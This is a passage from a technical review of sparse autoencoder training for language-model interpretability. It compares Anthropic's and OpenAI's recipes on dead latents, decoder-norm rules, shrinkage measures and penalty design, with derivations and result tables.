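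Such collisions would be common only in very large dictionaries. If every input were equally likely to be drawn, about 11% of 100,000 dead latents would share a seed with at least one other, rising to about 70% with a million dead latents. The actual routine favours badly reconstructed inputs, which makes collisions more frequent. Even without a collision, seeds from similar inputs would give nearly identical latents.

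This explanation is inferred from the published routine. Anthropic did not name a cause, and may have drawn from a larger sample when training larger dictionaries. But if the explanation is right, dropping resampling would have removed most of the duplicates under either decoder rule.

### The April 2024 results

Anthropic reported that fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training with the new recipe. It also reported scaling dictionaries to single-digit millions of latents "without issues" on language models of various sizes, with the loss falling consistently as the dictionaries grew.

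The detailed results are for much smaller dictionaries. Each of the following SAEs had 131,072 latents and trained for 200,000 steps. The last column gives the share of the language model's prediction performance that remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations.

| Activations | $\lambda$ | L0 | Normalised error | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 5 | 39 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
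| Four-layer model, MLP | 5 | 70 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 82 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 5 | 33 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 10 | 9 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

These are respectable results, but Anthropic published no matching figures for the old recipe, and the table does not list dead latents. Bricken and colleagues had trained dictionaries of exactly this width in 2023, so comparing the two recipes was probably possible.

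Anthropic called the norm change its most important change, although it had not ablated every decision. Its earlier notes show that the effect of one fix could depend heavily on the others. In January 2024 it introduced ghost grads, an extra loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. By February it had found that ghost grads helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones. It had also found a bug that applied them to every latent at the start of training, and fixing the bug increased the training loss.

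In March, Anthropic reported that several earlier improvements no longer helped because other changes, including bug fixes, had superseded them. It promised to publish those changes later, and presumably did so in the April recipe. Some of the progress since 2023 may therefore have come from fixing bugs. The decoder rule could also stop helping under different conditions, as those earlier improvements did.

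### Dead latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries

A month later, the same recipe had far more trouble with dead latents. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They used the norm-weighted penalty with $\lambda = 5$ and counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of ten million tokens. Their percentages imply these approximate counts:

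| Latents | Share dead | Live latents | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 0.02 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1.5 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 21.8 million |

Widening the dictionary still helped, but with diminishing returns. About 54% of the 3.1 million latents added between the first and second SAEs were live, compared with 31% of the 29.4 million added between the second and third. Many latents were dead even though the SAE still had concepts left to represent. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

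In the 4-million-latent SAE, 35% of latents were dead, which is hard to reconcile with the April report's figure of under 1%. Anthropic may have based that figure on narrower dictionaries or smaller language models. In either case, free column lengths and the norm-weighted penalty are not enough to keep latents alive at this scale.

The length of training may be part of the problem. An SAE's training compute grows with the number of latents times the number of steps, and Templeton and colleagues chose the number of steps for their largest SAE to minimize loss for a fixed compute budget. At the budgets they tested, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, so larger budgets meant fewer training steps per latent. In OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the number of tokens needed for convergence on GPT-4 activations grew as roughly the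 0.65 power of the number of latents. By that rule, a dictionary 32 times as wide would need about 9.5 times as many tokens.

But more training does not always revive latents. Bricken and colleagues listed too many training steps among the causes of dead latents, whereas in OpenAI's runs with at least one remedy, the number of dead latents generally spiked early and then fell. It would take a longer run of the 34-million-latent SAE to tell which pattern it would have followed.

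The test for dead latents also becomes stricter as dictionaries grow. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token in each SAE, so in ten million tokens the average latent could fire at most about 2,900 times in the smallest SAE and about 90 times in the largest. Firing rates vary widely around these averages. Some of the 21.8 million latents may have represented very rare concepts that did not appear in the sample.

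### OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE

OpenAI kept the unit-norm constraint and had a much smaller share of dead latents. It trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, applying the same two corrections around Adam's step as Anthropic's 2023 recipe. Only 7% of the latents were dead by the same ten-million-token test, which leaves about 15 million live latents, more than in Anthropic's dictionary of twice the size.

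*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* attributes the low share mainly to two remedies. One is the transposed initialisation. The other is an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which resembles ghost grads. During training, OpenAI flagged latents that had not fired for about ten million tokens. For each input, it took the error left by the main reconstruction, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and rebuilt that error from the flagged latents with the largest pre-activations (their values before the TopK step), typically 512 of them. Calling this second reconstruction $\hat{e}$, the full loss is

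$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

with $\alpha$ typically 1/32. A dead latent thus receives a gradient towards whatever the live latents have missed. This adds about 10% to the cost of training.

OpenAI trained TopK SAEs with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, a much smaller language model, and found that up to 90% of the latents were dead without any remedy for dead latents. Those SAEs also had unit-length decoder columns, so the same decoder rule can occur with 90% dead latents or with very few, depending on the rest of the training method.

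OpenAI tested the normalisation step on GPT-2 small, using an autoencoder with about 128,000 latents, 32 of them active at a time. Rescaling the columns slightly improved reconstruction. The published result does not include dead latents.

The ReLU SAEs that OpenAI trained for comparison are closer to Anthropic's designs. Those trained on GPT-2 small used unit-length decoder columns, a plain L1 penalty and four rounds of resampling. For GPT-4, OpenAI allowed decoder columns of any length, used the norm-weighted penalty, and gradually increased $\lambda$ instead of resampling. Both sets generally had few dead latents, no more than the TopK SAEs. An SAE can therefore use a unit-norm constraint and an L1 penalty without most of its latents dying. But Anthropic's complaint about the old recipe concerned large dictionaries, and OpenAI's comparisons between designs used dictionaries of up to about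 131,000 latents.

Put together, the reports look like this:

| Trained on | Sparsity rule | Decoder columns | Latents | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Norm-weighted L1 | Free | 1 million | 2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Norm-weighted L1 | Free | 34 million | 65% |
| GPT-2 small, no remedy | TopK | Length one | 2 million | Up to 90% |
| GPT-4, both remedies | TopK | Length one | 16 million | 7% |

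Each decoder rule appears with both low and high shares of dead latents, so the share clearly depends on other things, and the unit-norm constraint alone does not make wide dictionaries fail. The constraint could still be harmful in combination with an L1 penalty. The TopK results cannot rule this out, because a TopK SAE has no such penalty to push activations down. The table has no unit-norm SAE with an L1 penalty, millions of latents, and the newer initialisation and rise in $\lambda$.

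OpenAI's data on firing rates fit Anthropic's February explanation that the L1 penalty caused the ultralow density cluster. OpenAI's TopK SAEs had unit-length columns and a pre-encoder bias, like the SAEs of 2023, but no L1 penalty, and their firing rates formed a single peak without the cluster. AuxK may also have helped prevent the cluster, because it acts on latents that fire less than about once in ten million tokens.

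### How far the remedy carries over

Later work confirms that an auxiliary loss can greatly reduce the number of dead latents, and shows where it fails. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applies SAEs to the embedding vectors that a search system uses to match medical questions with documents. In dictionaries of 9,216 latents, thousands of times smaller than OpenAI's, adding the auxiliary loss cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 with 64 latents active at a time, and from 1,296 to 184 with 128 active.

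The auxiliary loss was less successful in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which trains SAEs on artificial data with known features. At an average of 15 active latents, dead latents became more common despite it in BatchTopK SAEs, and especially in Matryoshka SAEs (which train nested dictionaries of several sizes). Many of these latents still fired, but so rarely that they counted as dead. They resemble the ultralow density cluster, but neither design has an L1 penalty, so such latents can evidently arise without one.

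A TopK latent can die in two ways. Its pre-activation can be negative on every input, as in a ReLU SAE, or it can be positive but never among the $k$ largest. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that AuxK speeds up recovery from the second kind of death but not the first. In the worst cases, over 75% of latents stayed dead even with AuxK.

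The main finding is that the data can determine, before training begins, which latents will die. With identical settings, almost none of the SAE latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. The cause was a large constant offset in some coordinates of the activation vectors. An untrained latent whose encoder vector points away from the average activation gets a large negative input on every example, so it never fires.

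Simon and colleagues measure the offset by $\gamma$, the length of the average activation vector divided by the overall size of the variation around it. They derive the share of latents that ReLU silences at the start:

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $C$ is about 4.26 when the test uses 100,000 samples. The share is 1.7% at $\gamma = 2$, 20% at $\gamma = 5$ and 39% at $\gamma = 15$, and it cannot exceed half. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, those with higher $\gamma$ tended to have more dead latents (a rank correlation of 0.82). On AlphaFold3, subtracting the average activation cut the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%.

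This could matter for Anthropic's change of method, because the 2023 encoder subtracted a shared offset that started at the centre of the data, while the 2024 encoder subtracted none. In the SAEs that Simon and colleagues studied, latents that ReLU had silenced could recover as training slowly moved the shared offset toward the average activation. Latents can't recover this way under the 2024 method, so a latent that starts out silent on every input stays dead.

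But the offset cannot explain why so many latents died in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. All three SAEs were trained on the same layer and so had the same $\gamma$, and the formula does not depend on the number of latents. If the offset had made a large share of latents inactive at the start, the 1-million-latent SAE should also have had many dead latents, but only 2% of its latents were dead. Simon and colleagues also trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model in their study. For language models, the effect of width on training is more likely to be the cause.

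### Loss as a stand-in for feature quality

Anthropic chose its 2024 recipe based on training loss, which Templeton and colleagues defend as a practical shortcut. With $\lambda$ fixed at 5, dictionaries with lower loss tended to have more interpretable latents, a better L0 and fewer dead latents. They considered the measure imperfect and had "little confidence that it is optimal". Anthropic warned in its April notes that the link between loss and usefulness might not hold at sufficient scale.

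Loss is useful for comparing the two decoder rules because their objectives have the same minima. A difference in loss between otherwise identical runs therefore measures how much better one run minimized the objective, but not whether its latents are good.

The loss does not measure how many latents are dead, because a dead latent adds nothing to the reconstruction error or the sparsity penalty. Deleting all 21.8 million dead latents from the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would therefore leave its loss essentially unchanged. Those latents still wasted computation, and live latents in their place might have lowered the loss.

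Comparisons between dictionary widths are also unfair, according to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, because a wider dictionary gives the SAE more vectors to choose from and so makes low error easier to reach. An infinitely wide dictionary could contain a column for every possible activation vector. One active latent per input would then give perfect reconstruction, but the dictionary would have no structure to interpret. So the steady fall in loss as Anthropic widened its dictionaries is stronger evidence that training worked than that the added latents were useful.

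Anthropic had already met a case on real language models where better numbers came with worse latents. In its February 2024 notes it described replacing the L1 penalty with

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(B f_i)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants. This penalty pushes weak activations down about as hard as L1 does, but the push fades as an activation grows. At $Bf_i = 2$ it has fallen to 7% of its initial strength. Anthropic hoped this would reduce shrinkage, and the resulting SAEs did recover more of the language model's performance at the same L0, often by a wide margin. Yet their latents were much harder to interpret. Many more of them fired frequently, some on over 10% of inputs, and Anthropic could not correct this by changing the constants or the architecture. It put the idea aside.

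Templeton and colleagues provide more direct evidence of quality for the norm-weighted recipe, but they did not train a unit-norm SAE for comparison. They found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for people, places and abstract ideas, many of which responded across languages. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also fired on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. To check such latents, they had Claude 3 Opus score about 1,000 activating examples for each from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations matched the descriptions well for the first four latents they examined, which they had picked for being straightforward.

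OpenAI developed several measures that could be more informative than the loss. It tested whether single latents could predict the answers in 61 classification tasks, whether simple text patterns could explain when a latent fired, and whether removing a latent affected only a few of the language model's predictions. Larger dictionaries generally did better on all three measures. Raising L0, the number of active latents, made the text patterns worse at explaining each latent but improved the other two measures up to a point. The measures can therefore rank dictionaries differently from one another and from the loss. OpenAI used them to compare dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and activation functions, but published only reconstruction error for its decoder normalisation test.

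## Measurements of shrinkage

Removing the unit-norm constraint on decoder columns evidently did not eliminate shrinkage, since Anthropic still hoped to reduce it in April 2024. Anthropic published no measurements of shrinkage from before or after the change. In theory, the unit-norm constraint and the norm-weighted penalty should shrink activations equally. Other groups have measured shrinkage under the constraint, and Anthropic's published figures allow a rough estimate of it under the penalty.

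### Reconstruction bias

Dividing the length of the reconstruction by the length of the input can overstate shrinkage, because a reconstruction is also short when the SAE can't represent part of the input. Suppose an input of length 10 has a part of length 8 that the SAE can represent and a part of length 6, at right angles to the first, that it can't. The most accurate reconstruction possible has length 8, so the ratio is 0.8 even though no activation is too small.

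Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid this by finding the single rescaling that would make all the reconstructions as accurate as possible. Their relative reconstruction bias is

$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma'}\ \mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\frac{\hat{x}}{\gamma'} - x\Big\|_2^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x}\cdot x]}$$

If $\gamma$ is 1, no common rescaling would reduce the error. If $\gamma$ is 0.8, the reconstructions are too short, and multiplying them by 1.25 would help most. For the input of length 10, the possible measures compare like this:

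| Reconstruction | Ratio of lengths | $\hat{x}\cdot x / \lVert x\rVert_2^2$ | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 8, no shrinkage | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Length 7, shrunk by 1 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.875 |

Only $\gamma$ equals 1 when there is no shrinkage.

The first version of the Gated SAE paper calculated $\gamma$ with a wrong formula, which gave about 0.58 instead of 0.5 for an input of 1 and a reconstruction of 1/2. Sam Marks pointed out the mistake in the online discussion of the paper. He at first proposed the expression in the third column, then noticed that it falls below 1 for an imperfect reconstruction even when the reconstruction has the same length as the input. He wondered whether the usual measures of shrinkage captured anything real. Rohin Shah replied that this problem was the reason for defining $\gamma$, and that he expected even Gated SAEs to have a plain length ratio below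 1.

The corrected formula uses quantities that people already track during training:

$$\gamma = \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \mathbb{E}\|x\|_2^2 - \mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}$$

The old formula's error vanishes when $\gamma$ is 1, and the revised plot led to the same conclusion as the original.

Even the corrected measure can understate shrinkage, because the reconstruction includes the shared offset $b_d$, which the penalty doesn't include. Suppose the offset has length 10 and the latents should add a vector of length 2 at right angles to it, but add only half of that vector. Then $\gamma$ is 101/102, or about 0.99, although every activation is half the size it should be.

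### Shrinkage with unit-length columns

In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) trained SAEs with unit-length columns and a plain L1 penalty on six layers of Pythia-70m, a small open language model. Each SAE had 2,048 latents for 512-dimensional activation vectors. The average ratio of lengths was between 0.84 and 0.89 in the first five layers and almost exactly 1 in the last. Some of the shortfall in the first five must come from imperfect reconstruction, for the reason above.

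Rajamanoharan and colleagues published $\gamma$ for dozens of SAEs. These pairs from Gemma-7B have similar L0, and more than 90% of the latents were alive in every SAE:

| Place in the model | Standard SAE, L0 | Standard SAE, $\gamma$ | Gated SAE, L0 | Gated SAE, $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 6 | 15.4 | 0.72 | 16.4 | 1.01 |
| Attention output, layer 20 | 25.1 | 0.79 | 22.8 | 1.01 |
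| Residual stream, layer 13 | 14.3 | 0.81 | 13.1 | 1.00 |
| Residual stream, layer 20 | 16.0 | 0.81 | 15.6 | 1.00 |
| MLP output, layer 20 | 31.4 | 0.88 | 32.7 | 1.00 |

A stronger penalty made shrinkage worse. For standard SAEs on the attention output of layer 20, raising $\lambda$ from 0.00002 to 0.00009 cut L0 from 97 to 11 and $\gamma$ from 0.88 to 0.72.

A few runs had a $\gamma$ far above 1, so their reconstructions were too long. One standard SAE on the residual stream of layer 20 had a $\gamma$ of 2.18, with fewer than 10% of its latents alive. One Gated SAE at layer 6 reached 2.56. An L1 penalty should not produce overlong reconstructions at a minimum of the loss, so the standard SAE probably did not train properly. Gated SAEs remove shrinkage at ordinary settings, but not in every run.

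Shrinkage also depends on the data. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) measured $\gamma$ for SAEs trained on *board-game models*, which are small networks trained on the moves of a game, and found values of about 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello. A difference in $\gamma$ between two SAEs trained on different models is therefore weak evidence of a difference in their decoder rules. In both games, Gated SAEs had less bias than standard ones, as did SAEs trained with p-annealing, which gradually replaces L1 with a penalty that rises less steeply for strong activations.

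### Does the unit-norm constraint cause shrinkage?

The L1 penalty arguably makes training produce shorter reconstructions. If the active decoder columns have unit length and are nearly orthogonal, the length of the reconstruction (excluding the offset) is approximately the square root of the sum of the squared activations. When very few latents are active, this is close to the sum of the activations, which is the L1 penalty. The L1 term therefore roughly penalizes the length of the reconstruction.

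This describes the penalty fairly, but it doesn't show that the constraint causes shrinkage. The constraint doesn't limit the length of a reconstruction, because the encoder weights can grow freely. A latent with a unit-length column can contribute a vector of length 40 by having an activation of 40. If the columns can have any length and the penalty is weighted by their lengths, the penalty on that contribution is the same. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise treat the scale loophole and shrinkage as separate problems. The Gated SAEs in the table above had unit-length columns and almost no shrinkage, so the constraint is not the cause.

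The experiment behind the argument removed the norm constraint on the decoder columns but also changed the penalty. It used SAEs on every layer of GPT-2 small and passed the SAEs' activations through a tanh function, which kept them below 1. Random noise during training stopped the SAEs from relying on tiny activations. Their reconstructions were close to the inputs in length, while those of standard SAEs were clearly shorter. Both kinds of SAE preserved the language model's performance about equally well.

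But in this design the penalty did not depend on the length of the columns. A latent could contribute a vector of length 40 with an activation just under 1 and a column slightly longer than 40, and its penalty would be less than 1 (before the factor $\lambda$). The experiment is thus good evidence that shrinkage decreases when the penalty stops depending on the size of the contribution, but Anthropic's norm-weighted penalty does depend on that size. The new design also had slightly higher reconstruction error, took longer to converge and learned some columns that pointed in almost the same direction. One possible explanation is that an SAE with capped activations needs columns of several lengths to represent one concept at several strengths.

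### An estimate for the norm-weighted penalty

At a minimum of either loss, $\gamma$ follows from the size of the penalty. Let $r = \sum_i f_i d_i$ be the latents' joint contribution and let $P = \mathbb{E}\sum_i f_i\|d_i\|_2$ be the average penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$. Multiplying all activations by a common factor $c$ gives the loss

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - b_d - c\,r\|_2^2 + \lambda\,c\,P$$

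At a minimum, the derivative with respect to $c$ must be zero at $c = 1$, so $\mathbb{E}[(x - \hat{x})\cdot r] = \lambda P/2$. The best offset makes the average error zero, which means that $\hat{x}$ can take the place of $r$ in this equation. Dividing by $\mathbb{E}[\hat{x}\cdot x]$ then gives

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\lambda P}{2\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{x}\cdot x]}$$

This holds under both decoder rules, because the encoder can apply the factor $c$ in either case. It also means that $\gamma$ is below 1 whenever the sparsity penalty is nonzero, as long as reconstructions point in broadly the same direction as their inputs.

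Anthropic's April 2024 results include the L1 penalty and the normalised reconstruction error, which are enough for an estimate. Write $X$ for the average squared length of an input and $M$ for the average squared error. The same equations give $\mathbb{E}[\hat{x}\cdot x] = X - M - \lambda P/2$. For the one-layer model, assume that $X$ is 512, the number of neurons in the layer that Bricken and colleagues studied:

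| $\lambda$ | $P$ | Normalised error, $M/X$ | L0 | Estimated $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.2 | 0.031 | 100 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 0.066 | 39 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 0.131 | 20 | 0.91 |

These values are calculated, not measured, and they assume that the published L1 figures are sums of scaled activations and that the training runs came close to a minimum. If the layer had more neurons or the inputs varied a lot in length, $X$ would be larger and $\gamma$ closer to 1. With 1,024 neurons, $\gamma$ in the middle row would be 0.97. Whatever the exact value, norm-weighted SAEs should shrink their reconstructions, and more so as the penalty gets stronger, as the unit-norm SAEs on Gemma-7B did. The calculated values are higher than most of those for Gemma-7B, but the models are too different for this to be evidence for free columns.

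Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of shrinkage in plain ReLU SAEs trained with the norm-weighted penalty, even in 2025 or 2026. *SAEBench* comes closest. It cites Anthropic's April 2024 recipe for its ReLU SAEs, and its evaluation code computes $\gamma$, but it compares designs by other measures, such as how well single latents detect known concepts. Its SAEs cover seven designs, all trained on the same data in the same order, so adding a set of ReLU SAEs with a decoder norm constraint would allow a comparison of the two methods with fairly little extra work.

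### Fine-tuning without the penalty

One remedy for shrinkage is to remove the penalty that causes it once the SAE has learned which latents should fire. Wright and Sharkey added a scale factor for each latent between the encoder and decoder of their Pythia-70m SAEs. They then trained some of the parameters on 100 million tokens with reconstruction error as the only loss. Most versions converged within 20 to 30 million tokens.

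They had to leave the encoder alone. Every version that trained it made far more latents active, because no penalty was left to keep them off. The versions with a frozen encoder gave these average improvements over the six layers:

| Parameters in training | Fall in reconstruction error | Share of perplexity gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE, penalty kept (control) | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Scale factors | 6.0% | 15.6% |
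| Scale factors and offset | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Scale factors, offset and decoder columns | 8.8% | 24.1% |

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, and the gap is the increase in perplexity when reconstructions replace real activations. The control shows that extra training alone would have achieved almost nothing.

In the version that also trained the columns, the ratio of lengths in the first five layers rose to between 0.92 and 0.98. Wright and Sharkey suspected that missing features and encoder errors caused the remaining shortfall. The shortfall is not necessarily shrinkage, because an unbiased SAE that misses 15% of the input's squared length has a ratio of about 0.92.

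The scale factors also test the one-latent calculation, in which every activation falls short by the same amount, $\lambda/2$. If that is right, weak latents should need larger factors than strong ones, and how often a latent fires should make no difference. The first prediction held at layer 5, where the correlation between the factor and the logarithm of the activation strength was −0.71. The second failed because frequent latents needed larger factors, with a correlation of 0.79, most of which remained after allowing for strength. Wright and Sharkey point out that when a rare latent fires, it is more likely to be by accident, because of interference from other features. That may be why rare latents had smaller factors, since scaling them up would have enlarged these accidental activations as well.

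*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found that ReLU SAEs gained more than TopK SAEs from a short round of fine-tuning to preserve the language model's predictions. The paper offers shrinkage as one explanation, since the ReLU SAEs may have had more to gain because their activations were too small. They may instead have had more to gain just because they reconstructed worse to begin with, and the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

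### Why rescaling is not enough

Correcting the size of the activations does not correct the directions that an SAE learned under the penalty. To test how much this matters, Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a standard SAE trained on a one-layer language model, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and trained only a scale and a shift for each latent's magnitude. This gave the SAE the same architecture as a Gated SAE and removed the shrinkage, but it closed only a small part of the performance gap between the standard SAE and the Gated SAE. Most of the Gated SAE's advantage must therefore have come from better directions.

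An L1 penalty can tilt decoder columns away from the feature directions, as an example with two latents shows. Let two features have directions $u$ and $v$ at right angles, each with size 10, and let each latent's column start out along one of them. At $\lambda = 5$, both activations are 2.5 too small, so when both features are present, the reconstruction error is 2.5 along $u$ and 2.5 along $v$. Because the first latent is active, the error along $v$ turns its column towards $v$. When $u$ appears alone, the error turns the column back. If a fifth of the inputs that contain one feature also contain the other, and the activations are always optimal for the current columns, these two effects balance when each column has tilted by about 3 degrees.

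Without the penalty there would be no leftover error and no tilt. Once the columns have tilted, larger activations only produce longer vectors in slightly wrong directions. The tilt is the same under both of Anthropic's schemes, because the norm-weighted penalty has no direct effect on a column's direction. In real SAEs other effects can counteract the tilt, such as the push between columns that Costa and Tolooshams describe.

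Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the decoder directions on their own by replacing the encoder with a search for good activations for each input. Dictionaries from Gated SAEs were slightly better than those from standard SAEs at most levels of sparsity. Heavier sparsity pressure during training generally produced worse dictionaries. Even when the search was limited to 10 latents per input, the dictionary from an SAE trained with about 100 active latents was better than the dictionary from one trained with about 10. The best standard dictionary, from an SAE with an L0 of 99, was about as good as the best Gated one, from an SAE with an L0 of about 20. However, a standard SAE's L0 includes many very weak activations, so the figure of 99 overstates the number of useful latents.

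Shrinkage can account for far more of the error in a simple setting. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs with 128 latents on a toy model that represents 22 features in eight dimensions. For an L1 SAE with about four latents active per input, Bal re-estimated the activations while keeping the same latents active. The activations rose by 22.5%, which closed 91.2% of the SAE's reconstruction gap. The same procedure changed a TopK SAE's activations by only 0.05%. The SAEs also differed in the directions they learned. At about this L0, the TopK SAEs had a closely matching column for all 22 features, while the L1 SAEs had one for 77% of them on average, and adjusting the activations cannot supply the missing columns.

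### Penalties that spare strong activations

The penalty can also be changed during training so that it shrinks strong activations less. Anthropic's tanh penalty of February 2024 was an attempt at this. In the one-latent example, the penalty $(A/B)\tanh(Bf)$ leaves a shortfall of

$$s - f = \frac{A}{2\cosh^2(Bf)}$$

With $A = 5$ and $B = 0.2$, an input of size 10 gets an activation of about 9.8, compared with 7.5 under L1 at $\lambda = 5$. An input of size 3 gets about 0.5 under either penalty.

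Frequently firing latents that were hard to interpret came with the tanh penalty, and Anthropic considered whether L1's pressure on strong activations might normally prevent them. In the simplest version of this idea, only the total pressure towards lower activations matters, so a large enough tanh penalty should have eliminated these latents. It did not, and Anthropic had no good explanation. Raters found the latents of Gated SAEs about as interpretable as standard ones, so removing shrinkage does not have to make latents worse. The problem seems to be how the tanh penalty removes shrinkage, although Anthropic returned to a tanh penalty in 2025.

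Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the L1 penalty but give each latent its own weight, based on how active it has recently been. Latents with high average activation get a small weight and are barely shrunk, while nearly inactive ones get a large weight. To keep the activations stable, they add a penalty on squared activations, which causes some shrinkage of its own. For one latent with a unit-length column, their loss gives

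$$f = \frac{s - \lambda_1 w}{1 + 2\lambda_2}$$

where $w$ is the latent's weight and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the coefficients of the two penalties. Lowering $w$ from 1 to 0.1 cuts the L1 part of the shortfall to a tenth. Anthropic's weight, the length of the column, can't do this, because its penalty is invariant to rescaling.

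## Later methods that depend on decoder norms

Anthropic dropped the L1 penalty in its January 2025 recipe but kept multiplying each activation by the length of its decoder column. Some TopK-style methods use the same scaled activation to rank latents. In crosscoders, each latent has several decoder vectors, and researchers compare the lengths of these vectors to see where a concept is present.

### The January 2025 recipe

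Anthropic replaced ReLU with JumpReLU, which gives each latent a positive threshold $\theta_i$. The encoder first computes the pre-activation $\pi_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$. If $\pi_i$ is above the threshold, the activation $f_i$ equals $\pi_i$, and otherwise it is zero. The loss has three terms:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\big(c\, f_i\, \|d_i\|_2\big) + \lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - \pi_i)\,\|d_i\|_2$$

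The tanh function rises steeply from zero and levels off at 1. With Anthropic's $c$ of 4, a contribution of length 0.5 receives 96% of the maximum penalty, and one of length 1 receives 99.9%. Strong activations therefore barely shrink. For one latent at $\lambda_S = 10$, a contribution of length 1 is 0.027 too short, and longer ones are off by less, whereas L1 at $\lambda = 5$ shortens every contribution by 2.5. But activating the latent adds almost the full penalty of 10, so it lowers the loss only if the input's size along the decoder column is more than about 3.2, the square root of 10.

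Anthropic set aside a tanh penalty in February 2024 because it led to frequently firing latents that were hard to interpret. The January 2025 note gives no interpretability results, so it is unclear whether JumpReLU solved that problem.

The last term is the pre-activation loss, which acts on latents that are not firing. Anthropic's published formula has $f_i$ in place of $\pi_i$, but $f_i$ is zero for a silent latent, so that version would send almost no gradient to the latent's encoder. The term's name suggests that Anthropic meant the pre-activation. In that form, whenever a latent is silent on an input, the loss pushes the latent's pre-activation up with strength $\lambda_P\|d_i\|_2$. The bias rises, and the encoder vector turns towards the average of those inputs, until the latent starts to fire. The term only gets dead latents firing again, and the reconstruction error then has to make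 them useful, whereas OpenAI's AuxK loss trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

The coefficient $\lambda_P$ is only 0.000003 because almost every latent is inactive on almost every input. With a million latents and 100 active at a time, inactive cases outnumber active ones by about 10,000 to one. A dead latent's encoder can still change quickly, because it receives no other gradient and Adam divides each gradient by its typical size. At Anthropic's default learning rate of 0.0002, the bias alone could rise by 1 in about 5,000 steps, provided the gradient stays well above the small constant in Adam's denominator. A live latent receives much larger gradients from the reconstruction error, so the term hardly affects it.

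Anthropic found the pre-activation loss "extremely helpful" against dead latents but gave no figures. It also changed other settings that affect dead latents. The encoder biases start at values that make about 10,000 latents fire on each input, which Anthropic considers important for avoiding dead latents. The sparsity coefficient rises over the whole training run instead of only the first 5%. The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder multiplied by $n/m$, where $m$ is the number of latents. This factor counteracts the growth of the initial reconstruction with dictionary size. As in 2024, Anthropic did not test all of these choices separately.

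After training, Anthropic again converts the SAE to unit-length columns, and its note lists the same four updates as in 2024. JumpReLU needs a fifth, because the threshold must scale with the encoder:

$$\theta_i' = \theta_i\,\|d_i\|_2$$

Suppose a latent has a threshold of 1 and a column of length 0.5. A pre-activation of 1.6 makes it fire. The conversion turns 1.6 into 0.8, so the latent would stop firing if its threshold remained at 1.

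### Which penalties need the column length

Under L1 it makes no difference whether the column length multiplies the activation or the finished penalty. Under a curved penalty such as tanh it does. The following table shows a latent that always contributes a vector of length 0.5, with different splits between activation and column:

| Column length | Activation | $\tanh(4f)$ | $\tanh(4f)\,\lVert d\rVert_2$ | $\tanh(4f\,\lVert d\rVert_2)$ |
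|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.97 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.96 |

Without any weighting, lengthening a latent's decoder column and shrinking its activation to match lowers the tanh penalty, as it does under plain L1. If the column length multiplies the tanh from outside, shortening the column and raising the activation lowers the penalty instead. Placing the length inside the tanh prevents both, because the product of activation and column length does not change under such rescaling. The same holds for any other function of that product. With unit-length columns, all three versions are the same.

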